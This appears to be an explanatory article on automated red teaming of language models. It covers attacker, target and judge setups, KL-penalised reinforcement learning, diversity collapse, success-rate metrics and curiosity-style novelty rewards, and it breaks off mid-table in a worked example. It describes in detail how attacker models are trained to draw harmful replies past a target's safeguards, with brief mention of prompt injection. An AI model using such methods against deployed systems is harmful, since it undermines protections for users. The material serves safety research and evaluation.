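# Novelty Rewards in Automated Red Teaming: Harmfulness, Variety and Coverage

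## What is automated red teaming, and why does variety matter?

In automated red teaming, one language model tests another. An attacker model writes prompts, the target model responds, and a judge, usually a classifier or another language model, scores how harmful each response is. Developers use the method to find harmful behaviour before users do, and to collect examples for training the target to avoid it. Many researchers also train the attacker by rewarding it when it succeeds. An attacker trained this way tends to settle on a few prompts that work. One common remedy is a novelty reward, which is higher the less a prompt resembles earlier ones.

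### Red teaming by people

People did red teaming by hand before it was automated, and they still do. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) cites a 2023 US Executive Order, which defines the practice as organised testing meant to uncover an AI system's weaknesses. In manual red teaming, testers write the prompts themselves and assess the system's responses.

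In a large early example from the AI company Anthropic, *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues, 2022), 324 crowdworkers in the United States held open-ended conversations with chatbots and tried to draw out offensive or harmful replies. They made 38,961 attacks and, by their own ratings, succeeded about 35% of the time. Three reviewers rated a sample of the transcripts again on the same five-point scale, and agreement on what counted as success was poor to fair, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.32 (1 is perfect agreement).

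The collection was large, but its variety was uneven. About 50 workers produced about 80% of the attacks. Some of them reused one template and changed a few words each time, which made sense because most were paid by the set of conversations completed. The models' training data included Python code, yet the researchers observed no attack that tried to obtain harmful code. The dataset also lacked a type of role-play attack that they knew of from informal tests inside the company.

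Manual work at this scale is also expensive. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026), which announces an automated attacker, adds that human exercises cannot produce enough attacks, or diverse enough ones, to train a robust model.

### Attacker, target and judge

To see how automated red teaming works, suppose a public library runs a chatbot that recommends novels and must never give away an ending. The attacker, posing as a reader who has finished a detective story, asks for help remembering who did it. The target names the murderer. The judge scores the reply 0.95 on a scale from 0 to 1, where 1 is the worst possible breach of the rule. In another attempt, the attacker asks for the ending outright, the target declines, and the judge gives a score of 0.02.

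An attack's intent is what it asks for, here the ending of a novel. Its strategy is how the attacker frames the request, here by falsely claiming to have read the book. A quiz about the last chapter would be a new strategy for the same intent. A request for the names of other people who borrowed the book would be a new intent, and would expose a quite different fault in the chatbot.

Perez, Huang and colleagues at DeepMind set out this loop in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (2022). Their target was a chatbot built on Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters. The attacker was also Gopher, prompted to list questions one might ask someone, and the judge was a smaller version of Gopher trained to recognise offensive replies. They sampled half a million questions from the attacker without training it. The judge marked 3.7% of the chatbot's replies as offensive,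 18,444 in total.

That is a low rate, but the wide range of questions proved useful. The researchers also searched the replies to the same half million questions for any run of 13 words copied from the training data, and found 1,709 cases, even though nobody had written the questions with copied text in mind.

### Training the attacker

To raise the rate, Perez and colleagues used reinforcement learning, which trains a model by scoring its attempts. A language model writes by drawing one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with probabilities set by its internal weights. In each round of training, the attacker writes a batch of prompts, the target responds, and the judge scores the responses. The training algorithm then adjusts the attacker's weights to make high-scoring prompts more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. It never gives the attacker an ideal prompt to imitate. In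 the library example, if only two prompts in a batch of eight include a claim to have finished the book, and only those two score well, the next batch will probably contain more such claims.

Hong, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Curiosity-Driven Red-Teaming for Large Language Models*, write the usual objective in a form equivalent to this, where training looks for the attacker that makes the quantity as large as possible:

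E[ R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) ]

- π is the attacker, regarded as a probability distribution over all the prompts it could write. Given an instruction z, it produces a prompt x.
- y is the target's response to x, and R(y) is the judge's harm score for that response.
- π₀ is the reference model, usually the model the attacker started from.
- KL(π ‖ π₀) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far the attacker has moved from the reference model. It is the average, over prompts the attacker writes, of the logarithm of π(x|z) / π₀(x|z), and it is zero when the two models are identical.
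- β is a number, chosen by the researchers, that sets the price of moving away.
- E is the average over instructions, prompts and responses drawn at random.

The choice of β strongly affects whether an attacker can score well by repeating one prompt. Suppose an attacker writes only one prompt, which the reference model would write once in a thousand tries. Its divergence is the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. If the prompt scores 0.95 and β is 0.01, the penalty is 0.07 and the objective is 0.88, so the attacker still scores well. If β is 0.2, the penalty is 1.38 and the objective falls to −0.43, which is worse than leaving the attacker untrained.

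Researchers have given more than one reason for using the penalty. Hong and colleagues describe it as a way to keep prompts close to natural language and prevent gibberish, while Perez and colleagues added it to stop the attacker from collapsing to a single high-scoring output. The penalty can keep an attacker near its starting point, but no term in the formula compares a prompt with earlier ones.

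Two algorithms for making the updates appear repeatedly in this literature. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), from *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017), limits each step by removing the incentive to change an output's probability by more than a set ratio. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek used to train DeepSeek-V3 (*DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, 2024), samples a group of outputs for the same instruction and scores each relative to the rest of the group, so it needs no separate model to estimate the expected score.

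Perez and colleagues used an earlier algorithm, advantage actor-critic. They started with an attacker fine-tuned on the questions that had worked, and tried KL penalty weights of 0.3, 0.35 and 0.4. In their version, the weights on the penalty and the harm score add up to 1, so a penalty weight of 0.3 leaves 0.7 for the harm score. At 0.3, more than 40% of the target's replies were offensive, over ten times the rate without training. But 78% of the attacker's questions contained the word "invisible", because the attacker had found one hypothetical question that worked and was producing versions of it.

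At a penalty weight of 0.4, the questions were about as effective and as varied as those written by paid human adversaries for an earlier dataset. Variety was measured by Self-BLEU, which is low when questions share few short word sequences with others in the set. Perez and colleagues acknowledged that they were trading variety for reward when they lowered the penalty. None of the methods on their frontier, from plain prompting to reinforcement learning, beat another on both effectiveness and variety.

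Those models date from 2022, and the problem persists in later work, though the results are more mixed. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026), reinforcement learning again raised success, but the best trained attackers' successful attacks were on average slightly less varied than those of the untrained model, Qwen3-8B. Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones also appeared to be more varied, so greater success does not always mean less variety. *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), the paper behind OpenAI's announcement, reports that in preliminary runs against a single target, the attacker often narrowed to one class of strategies. Researchers call this narrowing diversity collapse, and *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026) argues for tracking the distribution of attacks alongside their success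 rate.

### Two uses, two kinds of variety

How much a collapse in variety matters depends on what the attacks are for. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) gives two uses for attacks, evaluating models and training them to be safer.

Evaluation means estimating where a model fails, so the attacks should cover many intents and strategies, and a few confirmed examples of each flaw are enough. Once the library knows that falsely claiming to have read the book gets the model to reveal the ending, a fortieth version of the claim adds almost nothing. To estimate how often ordinary readers will run into the flaw, the library needs prompts that resemble what readers send, and an attacker trained to find failures is a poor source of those. Even when a large test finds no failures, Perez and colleagues treat the result as evidence of low risk only for the kind of prompts tested.

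Repair means producing data for safety tuning, in which developers train the target further on discovered attacks paired with safe responses. More versions of a known attack may be useful here. Wallace and colleagues point out that attack sets are limited in size, and that models can quickly overfit to the patterns in them while remaining vulnerable to an adversary who adapts. For example, a chatbot trained on one sentence might learn to refuse that sentence and little else. Wallace and colleagues therefore want an attacker that produces different types of attack even for the same goal. Covering many intents still matters, because safety tuning can hardly fix faults that nobody has found. Whether training on more varied attacks makes a target safer is an empirical question.

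So a reward that yields only new wordings could help somewhat with repair but almost not at all with evaluation. OpenAI's 2024 account also warns that, while automated attackers often repeat known strategies, they may instead produce varied, novel attacks that do not work. For example, a thousand unrelated questions that the library's chatbot answers properly would be varied but would expose no failures.

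### What a success rate leaves out

The usual measure of an attacker is its attack success rate (ASR). *Prompt Optimization and Evaluation for LLM Automated Red Teaming* (2025) defines it as the proportion of attempts that get past a model's safeguards, and notes that definitions vary between studies. In most experiments, ASR is the share of attacks whose responses the judge counts as harmful.

Suppose two attackers each make 1,000 attempts on the library's chatbot. The first succeeds 900 times, an ASR of 90%, but always by claiming to have finished the book, so it finds only one flaw. The second succeeds 100 times, and its successes expose 60 separate flaws, such as the chatbot giving endings away in quizzes, summaries for schools and answers about the film of the book. Yet its ASR is 10%, so a ranking by ASR would rate the first attacker nine times better.

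The ranking looks even worse after a repair. If the library fixes the flaw about finished books and replays both sets of attacks, the rate for the 900 drops from 90% to zero, and the chatbot looks safe even though nearly all of the 60 flaws remain. Counting flaws also has weaknesses. A single flaw that any reader might stumble on could matter more than dozens of obscure ones, and the count depends on a rule for deciding when two attacks exploit the same flaw.

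One partial correction is ASR@k, the share of intents for which at least one of k attacks succeeds. Suppose an attacker makes ten attempts at each of 100 intents, and 100 of the 1,000 attempts succeed. Plain ASR is 10% however those successes are distributed. ASR@10 is 100% if every intent has one success, but only 10% if all the successes fall on ten intents. ASR@k still covers only the intents on the list, and an attacker that succeeds on all of them with one trick scores 100%.

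Results for OpenAI's attacker, GPT-Red, show how much such definitions matter. OpenAI tested it on prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that the target reads while doing a task, and reports successful attacks in 84% of scenarios for GPT-Red and 13% for human red-teamers. These percentages cover only a list of scenarios fixed beforehand, so they don't measure the ability to find new ones. Wallace and colleagues add in a footnote that people may still find scenarios or classes of attack that GPT-Red would miss. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue more generally that many conclusions drawn from comparing success rates rest on unlike quantities or on measurements of low validity.

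Hong and colleagues aim to increase coverage, which is how much the attacker has found of the full range of prompts that make the target fail. A success rate doesn't measure this. They proposed adding a reward for novelty to the objective, an idea they took from work on curiosity in reinforcement learning. The reward depends on a measure of similarity between texts, and the attacker could earn it in different ways. In the library example, it might keep claiming to have finished the book, in new words each time, or it might find that the chatbot also gives out borrowers' names. Does a novelty reward lead the attacker to more kinds of harm, or only to more wordings?

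## Why does an attacker trained for success repeat itself?

Diversity collapse follows partly from the training objective itself, and partly from the way training algorithms learn from samples.

### The best attacker, with and without a penalty

Suppose first that there is no KL penalty. Let R(x) be the average harm score of the target's responses to attack x. An attacker that writes x with probability π(x) earns, on average,

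Σ π(x) · R(x)

This is a weighted average of the scores, so it cannot exceed the largest score. The best attacker therefore puts all its probability on the highest-scoring attack. In the library example, if the false claim to have read the book scores 0.9 and the quiz scores 0.8, every quiz lowers the average, so the best attacker never writes one.

If several attacks tie for the top score, the objective ranks none of them above the others. Ties are common when the judge gives only 1 for success and 0 for failure. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that with such a reward, a model that always repeats one successful output earns as much as a model that spreads its probability over all successful outputs.

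With the KL penalty, the objective given earlier can be written as

Σ π(x) · R(x) − β · Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / π₀(x) )

To find its maximum, consider moving a tiny amount of probability from one attack to another. At the best distribution no such move can help, so a little extra probability must be worth the same on every attack. Differentiating with respect to π(x) gives that worth as R(x) − β · log( π(x) / π₀(x) ) − β. Setting this equal to a constant and solving for π(x) gives

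π(x) ∝ π₀(x) · exp( R(x) / β )

The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side must be divided by its total so that the probabilities add up to 1. The best attacker is therefore the reference model with each attack's probability multiplied by a factor that grows exponentially with the attack's score. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) sets out the same steps with a Lagrange multiplier.

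For any two attacks a and b, dividing one formula by the other gives their odds:

π(a) / π(b) = [ π₀(a) / π₀(b) ] · exp( (R(a) − R(b)) / β )

*KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* (GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues, 2025) uses these odds to explain why trained models lose variety ("mode collapse" is another name for diversity collapse). With the earlier scores of 0.9 and 0.8 and a β of 0.05, the difference of 0.1 divided by β is 2, so training multiplies the reference odds by e², about 7.4. If the reference model wrote the claim and the quiz equally often, the claim makes up 88% of their combined output after training. At a β of 0.01, the same difference multiplies the odds by e¹⁰, about 22,000.

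The quiz's probability never reaches zero. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a KL penalty keeps the best policy's probability of every output above zero, and describes this as avoiding mode collapse. But a tester who draws a thousand attacks will probably not see one that turns up once in 22,000 draws, so this guarantee does little to ensure variety in practice.

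Now suppose the claim and the quiz both score 0.9, and the reference model writes the claim 50 times as often as the quiz. The difference in scores is zero, so the exponential factor is 1, and the best attacker still writes the claim 50 times as often, even though the quiz is equally harmful. Lowering β does not help, as GX-Chen and colleagues note, because zero divided by any β is still zero.

For a judge that gives only 1 or 0, Dymetman proves that as β approaches zero, the best policy approaches the reference model with its failures removed. In his example, the reference model produces five possible outputs with probabilities 0.10, 0.22, 0.18, 0.25 and 0.25, and only the first three succeed. In the limit, the probabilities of those three double to 0.20, 0.44 and 0.36, so their ratios stay the same.

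Perez and colleagues found that a larger β makes attacks more varied but less often successful. Hong and colleagues attribute the lower success rate to the reference model, which may be poor at red teaming and which a heavy penalty forces the attacker to imitate. Under the formula, if 4% of the reference model's attacks succeed and the judge scores each attack 1 or 0, the best attacker succeeds 86% of the time at a β of 0.2 but only 10% at a β of 1.

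### How copies add up

The formula describes the best possible attacker, but training may not reach it. One reason is that a neural network may be unable to represent the ideal distribution, so training produces a different one. Dymetman compares two candidates for his five outputs. One stays close to the ideal mix and succeeds 93% of the time, while the other puts 88% of its probability on a single output and succeeds 98% of the time. With his numbers, the objective is higher for the concentrated candidate whenever β is below about 0.064, because the extra five percentage points of success then outweigh the loss of most of the variety.

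A more direct cause is how algorithms such as GRPO learn. GRPO gives each attack a relative score, called its advantage, which is the attack's reward minus the group's average reward, divided by the group's standard deviation. Suppose 4 of the 16 attacks in a group succeed and earn 1 each, and the rest earn 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433. Each success gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433, or about +1.73, and each failure gets about −0.58.

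These figures are the same whether the four successes are four different attacks or four copies of one. If three are versions of the claim to have read the book and one is a quiz, the claim receives a total push of about 5.2 and the quiz 1.73, so the next group will probably contain more versions of the claim.

*Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (Lochab, Li and Zhang, 2026) analyses this feedback. On average, an update reinforces a successful output in proportion to its current probability, so the gap between common and rare successes tends to widen with every update. Eventually the rare ones stop appearing in the samples. An attack with a probability of 0.5% appears in only about 8% of groups of 16 samples. When it is absent, the update doesn't reinforce it, and its probability falls as those of other attacks rise.

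The analysis was tested on a small simulated task with three correct outputs. Even when the outputs started with equal probabilities, training concentrated probability on one of them at random. Neither the analysis nor the test included a KL penalty, so they do not show how well one would have kept the probabilities balanced.

Chance is not essential. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, remove sampling noise from the problem and find that the logarithm of the odds between outcomes i and j changes at the rate

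p(i) · a(i) − p(j) · a(j)

where p is an outcome's probability and a is its advantage, here simply its score minus the current average score. Suppose two attacks always succeed, with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and every other attack fails. The average score is 0.4 and both successes have an advantage of 0.6. The rate is 0.18 − 0.06 = 0.12, so the commoner attack pulls ahead although the two are equally good.

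Sinha and colleagues' claim that collapse is unavoidable holds only when the objective is reward alone. With a KL penalty added, the optimal policy keeps equally successful attacks at the same relative probabilities as in the reference model. They accept that the penalty counteracts the pressure toward collapse, but say it needs careful tuning. They also tested the proposed cause directly by dividing each reward by how often its outcome appeared in the group. On a grid with several equally good regions, ordinary GRPO ended up almost entirely in one region, even with an entropy bonus to encourage randomness, while the modified version spread across all of them.

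### Evidence from mathematics and puzzles

Much of the recent evidence comes from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks a model's answers in subjects such as mathematics and coding. The reward is usually 1 or 0, like a reward for successful attacks, and many problems have more than one correct solution.

d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, built problems for which the checker also identifies which solution the model found, so that new wording cannot pass for a new solution. They trained the model Qwen2.5-3B with three algorithms on five kinds of task. In 14 of the 15 combinations, two correct answers to the same problem were less likely to be different solutions after training than before. On the Python tasks, the number of problems that the model solved in more than one way fell from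 73 of 128 to as few as 22.

Like Lochab and colleagues, they conclude that concentration comes from the training process rather than from the reward of 1 or 0 itself. When they saved one example of every solution found and trained on all the saved examples equally often, both accuracy and variety improved. This supports the idea that rare solutions disappear because training stops sampling them.

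*Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) supports the same conclusion. On six sets of mathematics problems, correct answers were less varied after GRPO than before, by each of three measures.

Exactly equal scores may also be unusual in practice. *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026) argues this about whole strategies rather than single answers. It derives the same exponential formula for the strategies' probabilities over a stretch of training in which the mix of answers within each strategy barely changes. The probability of a strategy that works 60% of the time, relative to one that works 50% of the time, would then grow by the factor worked out above, about 7.4 at a β of 0.05.

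Researchers disagree about the deeper cause. *Beyond Mode Collapse* (2026) attributes the repetition to reverse KL, the usual direction for measuring a model's distance from the ideal distribution during training. Reverse KL lets a model settle on one peak of that distribution and miss the others. GX-Chen and colleagues dispute this common view, arguing that variety depends mainly on the strength of the penalty and on how differences in score compare with differences in reference probability.

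*The Choice of Divergence* (2025) instead attributes the loss of variety to a known difficulty in training neural networks on one thing after another, and argues that reinforcement learning need not cause it when the policy is a simple table of probabilities. The simulated task of Lochab and colleagues is evidence against this argument, because the policy was close to such a table and still collapsed, though it was trained without a KL penalty.

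### An attacker followed through training

The most detailed evidence for red teaming comes from two preprints by Chris Tava. The earlier, *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed three training runs in which the attacker and the target both learned. The attacker was Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, and the target was the smaller Phi-4-mini-instruct. A classifier from the HarmBench benchmark served as judge, and the reward was 1 for success and 0 for failure.

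Tava measured variety with attack diversity retention (ADR). The attacker writes eight attacks for each of 26 intents kept out of training, and an embedding model converts each attack into a list of numbers. ADR is the average distance between attacks on the same intent, divided by the same average for the untrained attacker. A value of 1 means the attacks are as spread out as they were before training, and 0.5 means they are half as spread out. Because the experimenter supplies the intents, ADR measures how much the attacker varies its approach to a given request, not whether it finds new kinds of harm.

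After 24 updates of the attacker, ADR in the three runs was 0.63, 0.61 and 0.63. An automatic labeller also sorted the successful attacks into seven broad families of strategy. Requests framed as fiction or hypotheticals grew from 14% of successes in the first three updates to 63% in the last three. At the end, this family accounted for 79% of successes in one run but 32% in another, where three other families accounted for 17% to 30% each. ADR was nearly the same in both runs, so attacks can become more alike even when several families remain in use. Tava stopped the runs early after seeing interim results, which may make the statistical intervals too optimistic.

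The follow-up, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026), looks for the cause. It uses the same models and judge in three experimental arms, each with 24 iterations. In every iteration, the attacker writes 16 attacks for each of 96 training intents and then updates by GRPO, with a β of 0.005. In the co-trained arm, the target also trains on successful attacks after every second iteration. In the frozen arm, the target never changes. The third arm matches the co-trained arm but halves the attacker's learning rate, which sets the size of each update.

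| Arm | ADR, iteration 12 | ADR, iteration 24 | Attacks that succeed, iteration 12 | Attacks that succeed, iteration 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen target | 0.496 | 0.519 | 61% | 67% |
| Co-trained target | 0.891 | 0.552 | 50% | 84% |
| Co-trained target, half learning rate | 0.995 | 0.705 | 16% | 53% |

Success rates in every arm are measured against the untrained target, and the untrained attacker began at about 4%. At iteration 12, the half-rate arm's attacker had kept its variety, with an ADR of 0.995, but its success rate shows that it had learned little. When Tava compared checkpoints at which 40% to 50% of attacks succeeded, average ADR was 0.93 in the co-trained arm, 0.75 at half the learning rate and 0.68 with a frozen target. Only a few checkpoints from each arm fell in that range.

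### Six possible causes

Tava considers six explanations for the narrowing. One is that the target learns to refuse most attacks, leaving only a few that work. If so, an attacker facing a frozen target should have kept more variety, but in this experiment it narrowed about six iterations sooner than an attacker facing an updated target. Each update was small, at about 12 optimisation steps, so heavier retraining might have a different effect.

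Tava rules out one technical cause, an unlucky selection of training attacks that favoured some types. Each update used at most 512 of the attacks that carried a training signal, but the selected attacks were about as varied as the full set. Very large early updates cannot be the main cause either, because the half-rate arm had only small updates and still lost 30% of its spread. They may have made the frozen arm narrow sooner, since its second update was enormous.

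Attack length explains part of the fall in ADR. Attacks grew from an average of 221 characters to between 311 and 418, and in the earlier runs longer attacks tended to have more similar embeddings even before training. Adjusting for length raises ADR at iteration 24 to 0.57 with a frozen target, 0.68 with a co-trained target and 0.84 at half the learning rate, where length explains about half of the fall.

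The remaining two explanations work together and correspond to the two halves of the derivation. Tava calls one the success edge, meaning that some attacks work better than others regardless of training. In iterations 2 to 12, attacks that most resembled a success from the previous iteration succeeded 13 to 14 percentage points more often than other attacks on the same intent. This advantage was about the same whether or not the target was learning. Under the formula for strategies, with a β of 0.005, even a 10-point edge would multiply the odds by e²⁰, or almost 500 million. GRPO rescales rewards, so this figure is only a rough guide, but such a light penalty could hardly preserve the weaker strategies. The source of the edge is unknown, but it could be a weakness in the target, a preference of the judge or something in the attacks themselves.

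The other explanation is that the reward reinforces whatever has already succeeded. In all 72 updates across the three earlier runs, successful attacks were closer together than valid attacks as a whole. These comparisons come from only three evolving attackers, so they provide much weaker evidence than 72 independent comparisons would.

The three runs allow a rough test of the equal-score formula, which predicts that training removes failures without changing the balance among successes. In the first three updates, successes had 0.73, 0.77 and 0.87 times the spread of all attacks. If training had only removed failures, ADR should have ended near those values, but at the last checkpoint it was 0.64, 0.60 and 0.62. The spread was measured on training intents and ADR on a separate set, but the comparison suggests that the successes themselves became more alike.

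In iterations 7 to 11 of the co-trained arm, the most common four-word opening appeared in 7% to 16% of the training attacks. By iterations 21 to 24, a single opening appeared in 83% to 88% of them. The attacker also used much the same pattern for different intents.

Late in the co-trained arm, attacks with other openings still succeeded 52% of the time, compared with 62% for the common opening. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026), a paper on mathematical reasoning, distinguishes a model's failure to begin a valid kind of solution from its failure to complete one. In these terms, Tava's attacker had mostly stopped trying other openings, even though the ones it tried often worked.

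The link from reward to repetition is still an inference, because Tava did not measure whether an update made particular successful attacks more likely. In the earlier runs, a family's extra share among successes barely predicted its growth in the next iteration, with correlations between −0.01 and 0.15. In the three new arms, the correlations were higher, from 0.30 to 0.65.

Each arm also ran only once, with the same seed (the number that fixes a run's random choices). The frozen and co-trained arms had identical settings until the first update of the target, yet their ADR already differed by 0.16 at iteration 2. The co-trained arm's 0.891 at iteration 12 looks unusually high compared with the earlier runs, which had 0.70, 0.76 and 0.70 at the same point. The frozen arm's 0.496 is still well below all four of these values.

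Tava specified in advance the main comparisons at iteration 12, but the extension to iteration 24 and the analyses of causes were exploratory. All the results depend on one embedding model and one judge, whose decisions no human checked. No arm included a novelty reward. Tava suggests adding a reward term for differences between attacks and checking whether ADR rises while success stays the same.

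## How does a curiosity reward work, and what did its first test show?

Hong and colleagues tested a reward for differences between attacks two years before Tava suggested one. They adapted it from research on video games, where the problem was that in some games, learning programs almost never scored a point to learn from.

### Rewards for unfamiliar states

Reinforcement learning strengthens whatever behaviour led to a reward, so it has nothing to strengthen until a reward arrives. In the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, the player moves through rooms full of traps, and even a perfect player goes hundreds of steps between rewards. A program that presses buttons at random hardly ever reaches one.

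The remedy is a second reward, which the researchers compute themselves. In *Exploration by Random Network Distillation*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) write the total reward at each step as e + i, where e comes from the game and i is a bonus that is higher in unfamiliar states. The agent is the program learning to play, and a state is its current situation, such as the picture on the screen. Researchers often call this bonus "curiosity".

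The simplest bonus depends on a count. If the agent has been in a state N times, it might receive 1/√N, which is 1 on the first visit, 0.5 on the fourth and 0.1 on the hundredth. But the exact same screen rarely appears twice, so nearly every count would be zero. Bellemare, Srinivasan and colleagues (2016), in *Unifying Count-Based Exploration and Intrinsic Motivation*, replaced the count with an estimate. They trained a model to assign each screen a probability based on the screens so far, and looked at how much that probability rose after one more sighting. If the probability is ρ before the sighting and ρ′ after it, and both behave like ordinary frequencies, then

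ρ = N / n and ρ′ = (N + 1) / (n + 1)

where n is the total number of sightings. Solving for N gives

N = ρ(1 − ρ′) / (ρ′ − ρ)

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.03, N is 0.02 × 0.97 / 0.01, or 1.94, so the screen is treated as if it had been seen about twice. A new screen that looks like familiar ones can therefore have a count above zero the first time it appears. With a bonus based on this estimate, the agent learned to get through 15 of the 24 rooms on the first level of Montezuma's Revenge. Most earlier agents had averaged close to zero points.

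*Curiosity-driven Exploration by Self-supervised Prediction* (Pathak, Agrawal and colleagues, 2017) used prediction error instead. A neural network predicts what will follow the agent's action, and the agent's bonus is the size of the network's error. As similar situations recur, the network learns to predict them and the bonus shrinks.

Some things remain unpredictable, however. Pathak and colleagues give the example of leaves moving in a breeze. An agent that earns a bonus for errors in predicting every pixel could watch the leaves forever, even though they don't affect its task. To avoid this, they train another network to work out which action the agent took from the states before and after it, and measure prediction error only in that network's features. The leaves don't help identify the action, so training doesn't push the features to include them. An agent trained with this bonus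 and no points from the game got through a significant part of the first level of Super Mario Bros.

Burda and colleagues chose a prediction problem with no randomness. A network with fixed random weights converts each screen into a list of numbers, and a second network learns to reproduce that list for screens the agent has visited. The second network's error is the bonus. In a test on images of handwritten digits, its error on new images of a digit was smaller when it had trained on more examples of that digit. In Montezuma's Revenge, their best agent often found 22 of the first level's 24 rooms. Even agents trained without any points from the game consistently found more than half of the rooms.

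In each of these methods, the bonus fades because each visit to a state raises its count or gives the predicting network another example to learn from. Burda and colleagues describe such a reward as non-stationary, meaning that the same state earns different amounts at different times. By contrast, repeating an attack on an unchanging target does not lower its harm score on average.

### From game screens to prompts

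Hong and colleagues apply the bonus to prompts instead of game screens. In a game, an agent must cross several rooms to reach a distant reward, and the bonus encourages it to explore. An attacker, by contrast, can write any prompt at any time, and the judge scores the result at once. The bonus may still help the attacker find a first successful prompt, but it also lowers the reward for repeating that prompt.

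Counting works even less well for prompts than for screens, since changing one word makes a new prompt. Hong and colleagues therefore measure how much a prompt resembles earlier ones. As with the leaves in the breeze, an attacker could keep earning the novelty reward by writing nonsense, because a string of random letters resembles no earlier prompt.

The novelty terms in Hong's objective compare prompts only with other prompts and ignore the target's responses. This differs from the curiosity of Pathak and colleagues, whose agent earns its bonus from the consequences of its actions, although MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, also describes Hong's attacker as curious about the consequences of its prompts. In the library example, two quite different questions that both get the chatbot to name the murderer can earn more novelty than two similar questions that expose different faults.

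### The objective term by term

Hong and colleagues add an entropy bonus and two novelty rewards to the usual objective:

E[ R(y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀) − λ · log π(x|z) + a · W(x) + b · M(x) ]

The harm score R(y) and the KL penalty are the same as before, with β at 0.001, which is very light. The other terms are new:

- −λ · log π(x|z) is the entropy bonus. It is larger for prompts that the attacker was unlikely to write. The weight λ is 0.01, so a prompt with a probability of one in a thousand earns 0.069, and a prompt with a probability of one half earns 0.007.
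- W(x) is novelty of wording. It is the negative of the prompt's Self-BLEU score against earlier prompts. The weight a is 1.
- M(x) is novelty of meaning. It is the negative of the similarity between the prompt's embedding and those of earlier prompts. The weight b is also 1.

Both novelty terms compare a new prompt with every prompt the attacker has written since training began, but they detect different kinds of repetition. A paraphrase may share no word sequences with the original, so it scores well on the wording term, but its embedding will probably be close to the original's.

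In the experiments where the target follows instructions, the objective has one more term, described in the paper's appendix. A separate classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is gibberish, and the objective subtracts that probability from the attacker's reward. Plain reinforcement learning received the same penalty. MIT CSAIL explains that random, nonsensical text can trick the judge into giving a high toxicity score, so the penalty guards against false successes as well as nonsense that is merely new. Hong and colleagues found the term easy to optimise and concluded that most of the text was not gibberish. They report that the term reached −0.1 or lower, but their conclusion fits only if they meant −0.1 or higher.

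### What the entropy bonus does

The entropy bonus also encourages variety, so it is worth working out why Hong and colleagues needed anything more. Leaving out the novelty terms, and again letting R(x) be the average harm score of attack x, the objective is

Σ π(x) · R(x) − β · Σ π(x) · log( π(x) / π₀(x) ) − λ · Σ π(x) · log π(x)

*Learning When to Think* (2026) derives the best policy for the first two terms alone, by the same steps as the earlier section on repetition. The entropy bonus adds one piece to the derivative. At the best distribution, this quantity must be equal for every attack:

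R(x) − β · log( π(x) / π₀(x) ) − β − λ · log π(x) − λ

Collecting the terms in log π(x) gives

(β + λ) · log π(x) = R(x) + β · log π₀(x) + constant

Dividing by β + λ and taking exponentials then gives

π(x) ∝ π₀(x)^( β / (β + λ) ) · exp( R(x) / (β + λ) )

This is the earlier formula when λ is zero. A positive λ makes the power on π₀(x) less than 1, which brings the reference probabilities closer together. *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) derives a solution of the same form, in which a power of zero removes the reference model's influence by making it uniform. *Equivalence Between Policy Gradients and Soft Q-Learning* (2017), which Hong and colleagues cite for the entropy bonus, helps to explain why the probabilities move closer together. It notes that an entropy bonus is the same, up to a constant, as a KL penalty for moving away from a policy that makes every output equally likely.

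With the weights Hong and colleagues used, the power is 0.001 / 0.011, or one eleventh. Suppose again that the quiz and the false claim to have read the book both score 0.9, and that the reference model writes the claim 50 times as often as the quiz. With only the KL penalty, the best attacker keeps this ratio of 50 to 1. Adding the entropy bonus reduces it to the eleventh root of 50, or about 1.4 to 1.

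It does much less when scores differ. If the claim scores 0.9 and the quiz 0.8, the difference of 0.1 divided by 0.011 is about 9.1, and the odds in favour of the claim rise by a factor of almost 9,000. A drawback of the flattening is that the KL penalty does little to keep the attacker's language natural at these weights, at least for an attacker that reaches the optimum. If two prompts score equally and the reference model writes one a billion times less often than the other, perhaps because it is barely English, the attacker is only about 6.6 times less likely to write it.

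The formula also doesn't track what the attacker has already written. Suppose the attacker has ten equally successful prompts and chooses among them at random. Its entropy is the natural logarithm of 10, about 2.3, in both the first round of training and the hundredth, so it keeps earning the same bonus for the same ten prompts. Hong and colleagues point out that a small set of dissimilar prompts can have high entropy but poor coverage, missing most of the prompts that work.

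### Scoring a prompt against three earlier ones

A novelty reward needs a memory of earlier prompts. Suppose the attacker in the library example has written three prompts and now tries a fourth: "I finished the story, so remind me how it ends". The embeddings below are invented and have two numbers each, while real ones have hundreds. The new prompt's embedding is (3, 4).

| Earlier prompt | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the new prompt |
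|---|---|---|
| "I finished the book, so remind me who did it" | (4, 3) | 24 / (5 × 5) = 0.96 |
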